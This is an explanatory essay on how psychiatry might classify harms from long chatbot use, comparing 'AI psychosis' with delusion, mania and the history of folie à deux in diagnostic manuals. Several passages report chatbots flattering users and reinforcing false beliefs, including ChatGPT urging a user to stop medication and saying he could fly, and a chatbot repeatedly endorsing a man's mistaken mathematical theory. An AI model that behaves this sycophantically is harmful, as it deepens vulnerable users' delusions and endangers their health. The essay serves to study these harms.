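# Classifying the Harms of Long Chatbot Use: Psychosis, Shared Delusion, Crank Belief or Dependence

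## The cases in dispute and the psychiatric terms they need

Most people use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT without trouble, but some have come to harm after weeks or months of long conversations. Psychiatrists disagree about what kind of harm it is. The press mostly calls it "AI psychosis". Others describe these people as sharing a delusion with the chatbot, as cranks attached to a private theory, or as dependent users who cannot stop.

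Two Canadian cases show why these harms are hard to classify. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) takes both from a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation report. A 26-year-old man developed persecutory and grandiose delusions about living in a simulation after months of intensive exchanges with ChatGPT, and was hospitalized. A 47-year-old man became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. The chatbot had repeatedly endorsed his ideas, and he held on to them despite outside evidence against them. The younger man was psychotic by almost any standard. The older man may have been psychotic or manic, or he may just have been very confident and wrong, as some amateur mathematicians were long before chatbots existed.

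Each description implies a different cause and remedy. The usual treatment for a psychotic disorder is antipsychotic medication together with a form of cognitive behavioural therapy in which the patient learns to test beliefs against reality. For a shared delusion, which psychiatrists call folie à deux, the traditional first step is to separate the partners. A crank belief may need no medical treatment at all, and a dependent user needs help to cut down. Specialists already differ on treatment, though they could both be right about different patients. Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist interviewed for the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, puts limiting or removing the chatbot first. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous describes someone who is developing schizophrenia and starts to believe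 that the chatbot has supernatural powers. In that case, the schizophrenia will probably develop even if the chatbot is taken away.

### From a hypothesis to a headline

The idea that chatbots might feed delusions predates the cases in dispute. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial about it in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023. A gut feeling after trying ChatGPT prompted the editorial, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, summarises the argument. A chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine, and this mismatch might feed delusions, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. The hypothesis was narrow, covering only delusions in people already prone to psychosis. Østergaard had no verified cases and made up examples, such as a user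 who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot.

Press accounts of possible cases appeared in the spring of 2025. *Rolling Stone* collected accounts from relatives, including a teacher whose partner had come to treat ChatGPT as a divine mentor. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* repeated these accounts on the technology site Futurism, using the phrase "ChatGPT-induced psychosis". Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025) used the shorter term. In June *The New York Times* described Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about simulation theory and went on to spend up to 16 hours a day with it. ChatGPT encouraged him to stop his medication and told him he could fly if he believed completely. He eventually stepped back. Dolan reports that monthly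 views of Østergaard's earlier editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June.

By August "AI psychosis" was the common name on social media. Experts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025) called it an informal label, and the article likened it to "brain rot" and "doomscrolling". People also applied the label beyond the hypothesis, to romances with a chatbot persona, to supposed discoveries in physics and to the belief that a chatbot had woken up. Girgis notes that suicides after chatbot use often get the same label, though a suicide need not involve psychosis.

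Clinicians have different impressions of how often this happens. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected a wave of patients but it never came. He thinks press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical facts. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), told reporters in August 2025 that he had admitted a dozen people that year for psychosis after excessive chatbot use. Most of them described their conversations to him and showed him transcripts. Neither man was measuring a rate, and a dozen admissions cannot show whether the psychosis or the chatbot use came first. Karthik Sarma, also at UCSF, prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" for that reason. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he compares heavy chatbot use to the many showers a patient with bipolar disorder takes when an episode of mania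 begins, which are an early sign of the mania and not a cause.

### What a diagnosis requires

Two manuals define the officially recognized mental disorders. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), whose latest edition, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. The association's *What is the DSM?* explains that the manual gives criteria for each disorder and lists other conditions to rule out, but offers no guidance on treatment. The other manual, the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), covers all of medicine. The 194 member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) have agreed by treaty to use it when reporting health statistics, and ICD-11 has been the current version for that purpose since January 2022. The WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental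 disorders* (2024) describes the psychiatric part in detail for clinicians.

To make a diagnosis, a clinician checks which of the listed symptoms the patient has, how long they have lasted, and usually whether they cause distress or interfere with ordinary life. The clinician then excludes other explanations. For a diagnosis of brief psychotic disorder, for example, the patient must have had at least one symptom such as delusions or hallucinations for at least a day but less than a month, and must then return to their earlier level of functioning. If the symptoms last longer, or if a drug explains them, the diagnosis has to change. Written criteria make it more likely that two doctors will reach the same diagnosis, but the American Psychiatric Association warns that applying them still requires trained judgement.

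Most of these diagnoses describe a pattern without specifying its cause. Exceptions include the substance-induced psychotic disorders in ICD-11. "AI psychosis" resembles those names because it also names a supposed cause. To judge whether a drug caused psychosis, a clinician can look at the dose, the timing, the known pharmacology and whether the symptoms fade once the drug has left the body, but there is no equivalent test for a conversation.

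Neither DSM-5-TR nor ICD-11 contains AI psychosis. New entries are rare, and the 2022 edition of the DSM added only one, prolonged grief disorder. Anyone proposing another must provide data on its validity (whether it identifies a real condition), its reliability and its usefulness to clinicians. Some psychiatrists want a new diagnosis for chatbot cases. But according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5-TR)* page, the proposal open for public comment until April 30, 2026 concerned the severity ratings for autism. Clinicians can still diagnose a patient who fits no named disorder by using the DSM's "other specified" categories, provided they can specify the problem. The association leaves the use of these categories to clinical judgement.

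### Psychosis, delusion, overvalued idea and mania

Psychosis is a state of lost contact with shared reality. Girgis gives the standard list of four kinds of symptom, any one of which is enough: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech and disorganised behaviour. A hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, such as a voice in an empty room. (AI researchers use the word in a different sense, for a chatbot's false statements.) Psychosis can occur in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder but is not itself a disease. Sakata lists drug use, trauma, lack of sleep and fever among its other triggers.

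Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues reviewed press accounts of the chatbot cases and found clear signs of delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports. The term "psychosis" can still apply, because a delusion alone is a psychotic symptom. But the finding counts against schizophrenia as the usual explanation, and it makes the use of "psychosis" depend heavily on whether the beliefs really are delusions.

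*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the DSM-5 definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The manual also lists common themes, including persecution, grandeur, and reference, which is the conviction that ordinary events carry a message meant for oneself.

This works badly as a way of separating delusions from other beliefs. Plenty of healthy people hold religious convictions, or superstitions such as refusing to sit thirteen at a table, that no evidence will change. The manual's glossary deals with religion by exempting beliefs that other members of a person's culture ordinarily accept. But then a belief that counts as faith in a congregation becomes a delusion when someone holds it alone. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers a belief shared by a few hundred strangers on an internet forum,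 such as the belief that a particular chatbot has become conscious.

The boundary between delusions and overvalued ideas is also unclear. An overvalued idea is a strongly held belief that takes over a person's attention but remains partly open to doubt, so it differs from a delusion in degree. Girgis describes a scale on which clinicians in his field rate unusual ideas from 0 to 6. A score of 1 or 2 is ordinary, 3 to 5 is worrying, and only a 6, meaning complete conviction, is a delusion. Someone who is 99% sure still has what Girgis calls "an iota of doubt" and so falls short of a 6.

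The scale is useful because it can show changes in conviction. For Girgis, AI psychosis mostly involves chatbots raising a person's conviction in an idea they already had, for example from 20% to 30% or, in the worst case, from 99% to 100%. The scale has problems as a dividing line because conviction can vary from day to day, so someone might count as deluded one day and not another. Complete certainty is also common in people with nothing wrong with them. Girgis also holds that psychosis at full conviction can be treated but not reversed. That seems too strong as a general rule, since recovery is part of the definition of brief psychotic disorder, but it is closer to the truth for schizophrenia, the illness Girgis studies.

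Mania also matters here because it is easy to mistake for something else. In DSM-5-TR a manic episode is a week or more of abnormally elevated or irritable mood with increased energy, along with signs such as little need for sleep, racing thoughts, rapid talk, inflated self-esteem and reckless spending. Severe episodes can include delusions, often grandiose. The person is then psychotic, but the underlying illness is usually bipolar disorder, and treatment normally includes a drug to stabilise mood. Someone who writes to a chatbot at four in the morning about a discovery they believe will overturn physics could well be manic. The sleepless conversation might be a result of the mania, part of its cause, or both. Hudon and Stip mention a proposal that chatbots may help bring on or sustain mania by reinforcing elevated mood and grandiose thinking.

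### Form and content

Psychiatric diagnosis depends on the form of an experience rather than its content, so these cases should not be classified by what people believe. The German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers drew this classic distinction in his *General Psychopathology* of 1913. Suppose that a man in 1965 is certain that the television newsreader is sending him coded messages, and that a man in 2025 is certain that ChatGPT is doing so. Both experiences have the same form, a delusion of reference, although the content has changed with the technology.

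Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have always worked books, films, music and new inventions into their delusions. The review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes recent patients who felt that their smartphones were reading their thoughts or that social media platforms were choosing posts to harass them. A delusion centred on a chatbot is therefore not evidence of a new disease.

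Torous points out that a doctor can truthfully tell a patient that the television is a one-way medium and is not talking to him. A chatbot does answer, and its answers may become part of the belief. Jaspers's distinction helps classify an existing delusion, but it cannot show whether a medium that replies makes delusions more likely or harder to give up.

### What is different about a chatbot

Four features come up repeatedly in the arguments that it might. The best known is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It arises because developers train their models towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become too sycophantic. Chatbots also adapt to the user within a conversation. The model generates each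 reply from the text of the exchange so far, so an early false premise that went unchallenged still affects replies hundreds of messages later. The third feature is memory, which extends this adaptation across conversations, since some chatbots store details from earlier chats and use them in new ones. The fourth is that a chatbot, unlike a friend, is available at any hour.

The worry is how these features combine. A therapist treating psychosis is sympathetic but keeps asking questions that weaken the patient's delusional belief, and Hudon and Stip argue that a chatbot that mirrors its user strengthens the belief instead. According to Dolan, Østergaard connects sycophancy with theories that psychosis comes from giving too much weight to confirming evidence, which a chatbot that never disagrees can supply without limit. Constant availability can also lead to lost sleep and withdrawal from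 other people, which are themselves risk factors for psychosis.

So far this is supported more by argument than by measurement. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest that a vulnerable user and a sycophantic chatbot act on each other, but they present their version of the mechanism as provisional. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

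## Folie à deux from 1877 to the current manuals

In 1877 the French physicians Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret gave the name folie à deux, or madness of two, to a syndrome in which a delusion passes from one person to another. Psychiatrists now call the person who has the delusion first the primary and the person who takes it on the secondary. They still see cases in hospitals, but the current American manual no longer lists the syndrome as a separate disorder. Reviews of published cases have also undermined two of Lasègue and Falret's central beliefs, that the secondary is otherwise healthy and that separating the pair is a cure.

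### The conditions of 1877

Others had described such pairs earlier. *Crime and Folie À Deux* (1956) mentions a case that William Harvey noted in 1651 and a good clinical description by Sir Kenelm Digby from 1658. Lasègue and Falret's contribution was to ask why delusions spread so rarely, given how many people live with a deluded relative, and to propose the conditions under which they do spread.

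Bhutani and Huremovic (2021), in *Folie a Deux*, summarise three of them. The more active and intelligent partner imposes the delusion on the more passive one. The two live closely together without outside influence. The delusion also has some plausibility, because it draws on experiences, hopes and fears they share. A story about relatives hiding an inheritance could spread in this way, but one about neighbours controlling the weather probably could not.

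Lasègue and Falret also thought that the secondary must have something to gain. *A loucura como fenômeno transindividual* (Costa Pereira, 2006) quotes their remark that people give in to the pressure of madness only if it lets them glimpse the fulfilment of a cherished dream.

On this account the secondary was not really ill. Lasègue and Falret called such people "absurdly credulous" and regarded folie à deux as more a social phenomenon than a psychiatric one. They rejected heredity as a general explanation because the partners were often unrelated. In their view, many secondaries gave in only after a long and exhausting effort to bring the other person back to reason. They expected the secondary always to recover once separated from the other person. A physician named Wier had already recommended separation in 1563, for convents in which many nuns believed themselves possessed.

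The best-known historical pair are Christine and Léa Papin, sisters and live-in servants in Le Mans who killed their employer's wife and daughter in February 1933. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan discussed them that year as an example of shared delusion. He was struck by how alike their statements were and described the sisters as Siamese souls who formed a closed world. But they are a poor test of the 1877 conditions, because the court-appointed psychiatrists judged both women sane.

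*Shared Psychotic Disorder with Sexual Delusions* (Lew-Starowicz, 2012) describes a couple in Warsaw, Mr. D, a retired professor of 64, and his wife, Mrs. E, who was 61. Mrs. E believed that a woman who taught at her husband's university was luring him out at night, drugging him, having sex with him and making him sign financial documents. Mr. D remembered none of this but accepted it because he trusted his wife completely. He concluded that he must be mentally ill and wanted the hospital to commit him. The accused woman wrote to the university's chancellor that she had no relationship with Mr. D. He also had untreated erectile dysfunction and had not had sex with anyone for several years.

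On the ward, Mr. D began to doubt the story, but his wife visited every day, and each visit restored his conviction. A few days after his admission, she said that people she had hired had seen the mistress take him out of the hospital. He denied it at first, then agreed that it must have happened if his wife said so. When Lew-Starowicz suggested that Mrs. E should have treatment too, Mr. D did not object. The next day the couple said he had to leave because of his wife's confidential business trip, and he signed himself out.

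Much of this fits the 1877 description. Mrs. E was dominant, the couple saw almost nobody else, and a belief about an affair is plausible. Lew-Starowicz also guesses at a motive for Mrs. E. If another woman had drugged and exploited her husband, he had not been unfaithful, so the belief may have protected the marriage. The intellectual inequality is harder to find, because Mr. D was an academic and psychological tests showed nothing relevant apart from some loss of abstract reasoning.

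### Gralnick's four subtypes

Psychiatrists soon found pairs that did not fit the original description. In some, both people seemed to fall ill at the same time. In others, the secondary stayed deluded after being separated from the primary. French psychiatrists gave each variant its own name. In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and set out the four subtypes that textbooks still use. The definitions below combine those in Lew-Starowicz and in Bhutani and Huremovic.

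| Subtype | Who has the delusion first | Whether the secondary resists | What happens on separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed (*folie imposée*) | The primary | Little or not at all | The secondary gives up the delusion |
| Communicated (*folie communiquée*) | The primary | Yes, for a long time | The secondary keeps the delusion |
| Simultaneous (*folie simultanée*) | Both at the same time, usually after some trigger | Does not apply | Neither can be expected to recover |
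| Induced (*folie induite*) | Both are already psychotic, and one takes over new delusions from the other | Not part of the definition | The secondary's own psychosis remains |

Psychiatrists usually treat the imposed subtype as the one that Lasègue and Falret described. The match is imperfect, because Lasègue and Falret thought that many secondaries resisted for a long time, and secondaries in the imposed subtype do not resist.

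A more serious problem is that the definitions depend on the outcome of separation. A case is classed as imposed if the secondary recovers after separation, and as communicated if not. Separation therefore cures imposed psychosis by definition, and a doctor can't use that to predict whether a new patient will recover. For that, the doctor would need to know what share of all secondaries recover when apart from the primary.

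The subtypes are also hard to apply. Bhutani and Huremovic saw a 47-year-old woman with a stomach infection who wanted the FBI to escort her out of the hospital. Her mother, who was staying in her room, insisted that somebody had bugged it. The two had lived alone together for 27 years. Control of the conversation shifted between them during one interview, and the psychiatrists could not establish which of them was the primary. They think the subtypes have little clinical significance today.

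### Two reviews of the published cases

Most of the numbers about folie à deux come from two reviews. Silveira and Seeman (1995), in *Shared psychotic disorder*, analysed 61 pairs from reports published between 1942 and 1993. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, continued the work to 2005. They found 64 cases, 42 of which met their criteria, and printed the earlier figures beside their own.

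| | 1942–1993 (61 pairs) | 1993–2005 (42 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Married or cohabiting couples | 18 | 22 |
| Parent and child | 19 | 8 |
| Siblings | 18 | 11 |
| Friends | 6 | 1 |
| Socially isolated pairs | 53 | 27 |
| Primaries with schizophrenia | 24 | 13 |
| Primaries with delusional disorder | 6 | 15 |
| Secondaries with another disorder | 48 | 12 |
| Secondaries with a family history of mental illness | 33 | 12 |

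Counts are safer than percentages here, because some of the percentages in Arnone and colleagues' tables are wrong. The parent was the primary in six of 42 pairs, which the tables give as 7.1% instead of 14.3%. They also list 53 isolated pairs out of 61 as 84% instead of 87%, while Silveira and Seeman's own abstract gives 67.3% for isolation. The counts have problems too, since the table of diagnoses gives a total of 45 for the 42 primaries in the later series.

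Nearly all the reported pairs were close family (55 of 61 in the earlier series and 41 of 42 in the later one). Women made up a smaller share of secondaries than the old picture of a submissive wife or daughter suggests. In the later series, wives induced delusions in their husbands in 10 pairs, and husbands induced them in their wives in 12. Persecution was by far the most common theme.

The primaries had a wider range of illnesses than textbooks describe. Some had schizophrenia or delusional disorder (a long-lasting delusion without the other symptoms of schizophrenia), but others had depression, bipolar disorder or cognitive impairment, and one had obsessive-compulsive disorder.

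Some secondaries also hallucinated. Arnone and colleagues found reports of hallucinations in 25 of the 42 later cases. In 13 of these the secondary had the same type of hallucination as the primary but less intensely, in 11 it was just as intense, and in one only the secondary hallucinated. The figures for the earlier series are too incomplete to compare. *Hallucinations as the Primary Presenting Feature in "Folie à Famille"* describes a family in which the hallucinations came first. The husband seems to have passed them to his wife and son by insisting persistently, and the family then came to share the delusion that parasites had infested them. Such cases fit poorly with diagnostic criteria that mention only delusions.

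All these figures come from published case reports, and doctors write up striking cases. Arnone and colleagues also excluded from their review cases with more than one secondary and pairs in which the primary and secondary were not clearly distinguishable. Their sample therefore could not have shown that the roles are often unclear. These criteria would have excluded the mother and daughter whom Bhutani and Huremovic met, and also pairs who swap roles over time, as Lew-Starowicz notes some do.

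There was no comparison group either. To show that isolation makes delusions spread, researchers would need to know how isolated other families are when one member is psychotic and nobody else takes up the delusion. *Folie à deux ou le partage de symptômes comme modalité relationnelle* (Bout, Berhili and colleagues, 2019) raises the possibility that isolation might also result from the delusion, and its case from Fez, Morocco, illustrates this. A 42-year-old woman, K, accused her father of bewitching her, began to prepare her own meals and withdrew to one floor of the family house. Her sister H, 38, kept some distance from these ideas at first but followed her three months later. K's delusion seems to have produced the isolation in which H became deluded.

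Nobody knows how common the syndrome is. The usual estimate, from a 2003 review, is 1.7 to 2.6% of psychiatric admissions, though Marotte and Dantin (2026), in *Folie à deux*, still call the incidence hard to assess. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 psychiatric admissions a year would see about 20 cases annually, yet Arnone and colleagues found only 64 in more than a decade of literature. Either the estimate is much too high or doctors publish very few of the cases they see. Many pairs may never reach a psychiatrist because neither partner thinks anything is wrong. Others may go unnoticed because a hospital treats the primary and never meets the relative at home who shares the belief.

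### Whether the secondary is otherwise healthy

Silveira and Seeman concluded that shared psychosis probably occurs in people who were already predisposed to it and who live in isolation with a psychotic person. Arnone and colleagues went further and suggested that the primary may only affect when the secondary becomes ill, and that the secondary would have developed a psychiatric disorder anyway.

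The evidence for predisposition is fairly good. In the earlier series, 48 of the 54 secondaries with a recorded diagnosis had another disorder, and 33 of 61 had a family history of mental illness. In the later series, 12 of 42 had another disorder: schizophrenia in six, depression in three, bipolar disorder in two and cognitive impairment in one. Five had a recorded psychiatric history from before the shared delusion.

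These numbers count against Lasègue and Falret's account to different degrees. The other disorders in the earlier series were mainly depression, dementia and intellectual disability. The last two could make someone easier to persuade, which is close to what Lasègue and Falret meant by a weak intelligence. The six people with schizophrenia in the later series are a much bigger problem for the account, because they had a psychotic illness of their own. But that illness also makes it doubtful that they had folie à deux in the original sense. Each pair may just have been two psychotic people who influenced each other.

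The claim that secondaries would have fallen ill anyway has much less support. Nobody followed similar people who had never lived with a primary. Arnone and colleagues base the claim partly on a similar genetic risk, which they infer from finding no statistically significant difference in family history between primaries (10 of 42) and secondaries (12 of 42). The groups were small and most case reports gave no family history, so this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

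Shared genes cannot be the whole explanation, because 23 of the 42 later pairs were couples or friends. Genes are also a poor explanation for why the delusions match. Bout and colleagues point out that identical twins who both have schizophrenia rarely have the same delusions. They cite the French psychiatrist Gaëtan Gatian de Clérambault, who thought that the themes of a delusion and some of its emotional tone could pass between people, but the illness that generates delusions could not. That would explain how a secondary can have an independent tendency to psychosis and still get the themes of the delusion from someone else.

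Some secondaries seem to have been free of psychosis before the shared delusion. Mr. D had no known psychiatric history and reported none in his family. H, in Fez, recovered quickly from the delusion, but three months later she met the criteria for histrionic and dependent personality disorders. She counts as "otherwise healthy" only if that means free of psychosis rather than free of any disorder.

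### Whether separation cures

Treatment information exists only for the later series. Doctors separated eight secondaries from the primary without medication, and both separated and medicated another 13. Another 26 are listed under "medication alone". These figures add up to 47 for 42 people, so the groups must overlap. Only six secondaries had psychotherapy.

Arnone and colleagues conclude that separation is often inadequate. They may be right, but these figures show what doctors did, not how the patients fared. A psychiatrist who separates the pair and prescribes an antipsychotic on the same day can't tell whether separation alone would have been enough. Many single cases have the same problem. In *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*, for example, the secondary improved markedly after the sisters went to different units, but she was also taking an antipsychotic.

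Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005), in *Folie à deux*, report a more direct test from Kozhikode in southern India. A 40-year-old divorced woman had believed for eight years that her neighbours were using black magic and poisoned water to kill her and her son. She made him stay indoors and cut off his contact with the neighbours. The son, aged 20, had shared her beliefs for four years. When a stray dog bit him and he refused treatment, the neighbours took him by force for a rabies injection. Both mother and son then became much worse, and the woman's brother brought them to the hospital.

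The doctors put them in separate closed wards. They gave the mother antipsychotics and kept the son off drugs for nearly a week, to see whether his psychosis was imposed or simultaneous. If his mother had imposed it, he should have improved without her. His condition deteriorated instead, and they had to start him on antipsychotics. He recovered fully within a month. He then moved in with his uncle, and both patients were still well ten months later.

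So separation alone failed, although a week is not long for a belief that had lasted four years. Kumar and colleagues still classify the case as imposed, because the mother was dominant and had the delusion first, but they could not rule out a shared genetic predisposition. By Gralnick's definition, the son's failure to improve is evidence against the imposed subtype, so the classification depends on which feature a doctor emphasises.

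The sisters in Fez did better. K received the antipsychotic risperidone, while H received only medication for anxiety and still saw her sister, with a staff member present. Within 15 days H was cooperating with the staff and no longer wanted to return to the delusional ideas. K took five weeks to reach partial remission. H improved without an antipsychotic, and Mr. D's brief doubts in Warsaw also seem not to have depended on one, since the hospital was reducing his dose of risperidone at the time.

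*Folie À Trois* (Zuckerberg, Carter and colleagues, 2023) describes a psychiatric inpatient who believed that hospital staff were going through her locked belongings on behalf of a man she called "the businessman". Another patient befriended her and developed a similar but milder belief about the staff, which she stopped reporting shortly after the first woman went home. The timing suggests that separation ended the belief, but the second patient was in hospital for a psychiatric problem of her own, and Zuckerberg and colleagues did not know her diagnosis.

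Other cases had worse outcomes. Lew-Starowicz cites a review of identical twins in which most pairs improved only briefly or not at all after separation, and another study in which elderly pairs seemed less likely to do well. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) describes the treatment of a mother and daughter in Geneva who had lived in near-total isolation for ten years. With separation and medication, the mother's delusions of persecution disappeared within weeks, but the daughter, who was the secondary, recovered only partly, which is the reverse of what the 1877 account would predict.

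Separation can also do harm. After the first attempt to keep H and her sister apart, H threatened that they would both kill themselves. The woman with the delusion about the businessman also shared it with her sister, and she had nowhere else to live. Zuckerberg and colleagues judged that enforced separation would probably make her worse, so they encouraged her to see more of her other relatives, her friends and her church.

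Separation clearly helps some secondaries. The proportion is unknown because doctors rarely try separation without drugs, and hardly ever for long enough to be sure of the result. *Folie à deux* (Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna, 2026) still describes the information on prognosis as insufficient.

### From a disorder to an example in a list

The American manual has changed the name of the diagnosis twice. DSM-III (1980) called it shared paranoid disorder and applied it when the primary had delusions of persecution. The 1987 revision, DSM-III-R, renamed it induced psychotic disorder. By then the editors were replacing "paranoid" with "delusional" in the related diagnoses, because many delusions do not involve persecution. DSM-III-R also excluded people who had been psychotic just before they took on the delusion. DSM-IV (1994) renamed it shared psychotic disorder, with the code 297.3.

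DSM-IV had three criteria for folie à deux: the delusion develops within a close relationship with someone who already has a delusion; its content is similar to that person's; and no other psychotic disorder, mood disorder with psychotic features, substance or medical condition explains it better. The criteria require neither isolation nor a dominant partner. According to Lew-Starowicz, only the imposed and communicated subtypes could meet them, because in the other subtypes both partners have a psychosis of their own.

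ICD-10, the World Health Organization's 1992 manual, stayed closer to Lasègue and Falret. It listed the condition as induced delusional disorder (F24). The two people had to have an unusually close relationship and be relatively isolated from others. The secondary must not have held the belief before meeting the primary, and must never have had schizophrenia or a related psychosis. As Costa Pereira notes, under both manuals only the primary had a genuine psychotic disorder, and the secondary's delusion was expected to fade after separation.

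These exclusions were meant to keep the category pure, but they fitted the published cases badly. A strict reader of DSM-IV would diagnose a secondary who has schizophrenia only with schizophrenia, which excludes six of the 42 secondaries in Arnone and colleagues' review. They saw such cases as a reason to widen the category to include hallucinations and more kinds of illness in both partners.

The American Psychiatric Association, by contrast, dropped shared psychotic disorder as a separate diagnosis in DSM-5, published in 2013. A secondary who meets the full criteria for delusional disorder now receives that diagnosis, wherever the belief came from. One who doesn't meet them can be diagnosed with "other specified schizophrenia spectrum and other psychotic disorder", a residual category for which the manual gives "delusional symptoms in partner of individual with delusional disorder" as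 an example.

The manual gives no argument for this rule. The change fits the general practice of classifying a delusion by its form, since the source of a belief is not part of its form. It also means clinicians don't have to decide which partner is the primary and whether the secondary would have become ill alone, which the case reports show is difficult.

Bout and colleagues object that DSM-5 splits the syndrome between two categories and that neither captures it. A diagnosis of delusional disorder leaves out the relationship, which made these cases distinctive, while the residual category reduces the secondary's condition to something like credulity. They also object that the example covers only primaries with delusional disorder. This is a fair criticism of the 2013 wording, which would fit 15 of the primaries in Arnone and colleagues' series but exclude the 13 with schizophrenia. The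 2022 text revision largely fixed this problem by referring to a relationship with someone who has prominent delusions.

ICD-11 has no separate category for induced delusions either. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* explains that a working group reorganised the psychosis section based on an evidence review and consensus. The section's new title calls these disorders "primary" to distinguish them from bipolar disorder and from other mental or medical disorders that can include psychotic symptoms. "Primary" here does not refer to the person who had a delusion first. This account covers the new structure but does not explain why F24 was removed.

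A patient like Mr. D would therefore get a different diagnosis today. Under DSM-IV his diagnosis would have been shared psychotic disorder, and under ICD-10 induced delusional disorder. Under DSM-5-TR it would probably be delusional disorder if a clinician judged his conviction firm enough, and otherwise a condition in the residual category. Under ICD-11 it would probably be delusional disorder, and the diagnosis would not show that he got the belief from his wife.

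## Whether a chatbot can be one half of a shared delusion

The American diagnostic manual retains only one part of folie à deux, which covers the partner of a deluded person, and a chatbot cannot be deluded. Several researchers still compare chatbot use to folie à deux. Hudon and Stip call it "digital folie à deux", and other groups use similar names. They mostly mean that a user and a chatbot can strengthen a false belief by passing it back and forth. Some evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic. The comparison is much weaker as a way of classifying patients, because folie à deux was a diagnosis for the person who adopted someone else's delusion, and the user usually resembles the person who had the delusion first.

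### Comparing a chatbot with a human partner

The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre's column *How AI Chatbot Use Can Cause “Digital Folie à Deux”* (2026) compares chatbot users whose conversations he has read with pairs of people who share a delusion. As a trainee, he met one such pair, a woman and her ten-year-old son who were both in hospital with paranoid delusions. The mother had schizophrenia and based her beliefs on her own inner experiences. The boy had few other social contacts and no real symptoms of mental illness. He trusted his mother and repeated what she had told him.

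Pierre finds that both syndromes mainly involve delusions, without the hallucinations or disorganised thinking common in schizophrenia. The main difference, in his view, is that in folie à deux the delusion usually passes from one person (the primary) to the other (the secondary), whereas a user and a chatbot encourage each other, so neither is clearly the primary. But more than half of the secondaries in Arnone and colleagues' later series hallucinated, and some human pairs also have no clear primary.

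| Feature | Typical human pair | User and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Relatives who live together | Many hours of conversation, but no shared life |
| Isolation | Few contacts outside the pair | The user is often isolated, and the chatbot depends on the user for news of the user's life |
| Dominance | The primary leads | The user sets the topic, but the chatbot seems better informed |
| Who has the belief first | The primary | The user, in most accounts |
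| Direction of influence | Mainly from primary to secondary | Probably both ways |
| Effect of separation | Helps some secondaries | Unknown |

Isolation is the hardest of these to judge. A chatbot's training text includes the standard arguments against most popular conspiracy theories, but the chatbot can't check what users say about their own lives. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) gives the example of asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to recover a huge inheritance that one's mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to the mother or hiring a lawyer. On private matters, then, a chatbot is about as isolated as a relative who never leaves the house. It should be better at judging a supposed discovery in mathematics, but a chatbot repeatedly endorsed the 47-year-old Canadian's theory.

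The evidence on dominance is mixed. Users choose the subject, can tell the chatbot how to behave and can start a new conversation if they dislike the replies. Chatbots also tend to back down when a user challenges them. This suggests that the user is the dominant partner. On the other hand, a chatbot writes fluently and confidently about almost anything, and Pierre notes that some users come to treat it as a god. Lasègue and Falret expected the more intelligent partner to dominate, and many users would probably say the chatbot is more intelligent than they are.

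Diagnosis depends most on who had the belief first. Girgis thinks chatbots mostly strengthen people's conviction in ideas they already had. If so, the user is the primary, the person who had the delusion first. But doctors never had a special diagnosis for primaries and diagnosed them with whatever illness they had. A user who tells a chatbot about a delusion therefore needs the same diagnosis as someone who tells a sister about one.

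If the chatbot introduced the idea, the user would be more like a secondary, but the example in DSM-5's residual category would not apply. Even the broader 2022 wording requires the other party to be a person with prominent delusions, which rules out a chatbot. A clinician could still diagnose the user with delusional disorder, or use the residual category without that example, but neither diagnosis would record the chatbot's part.

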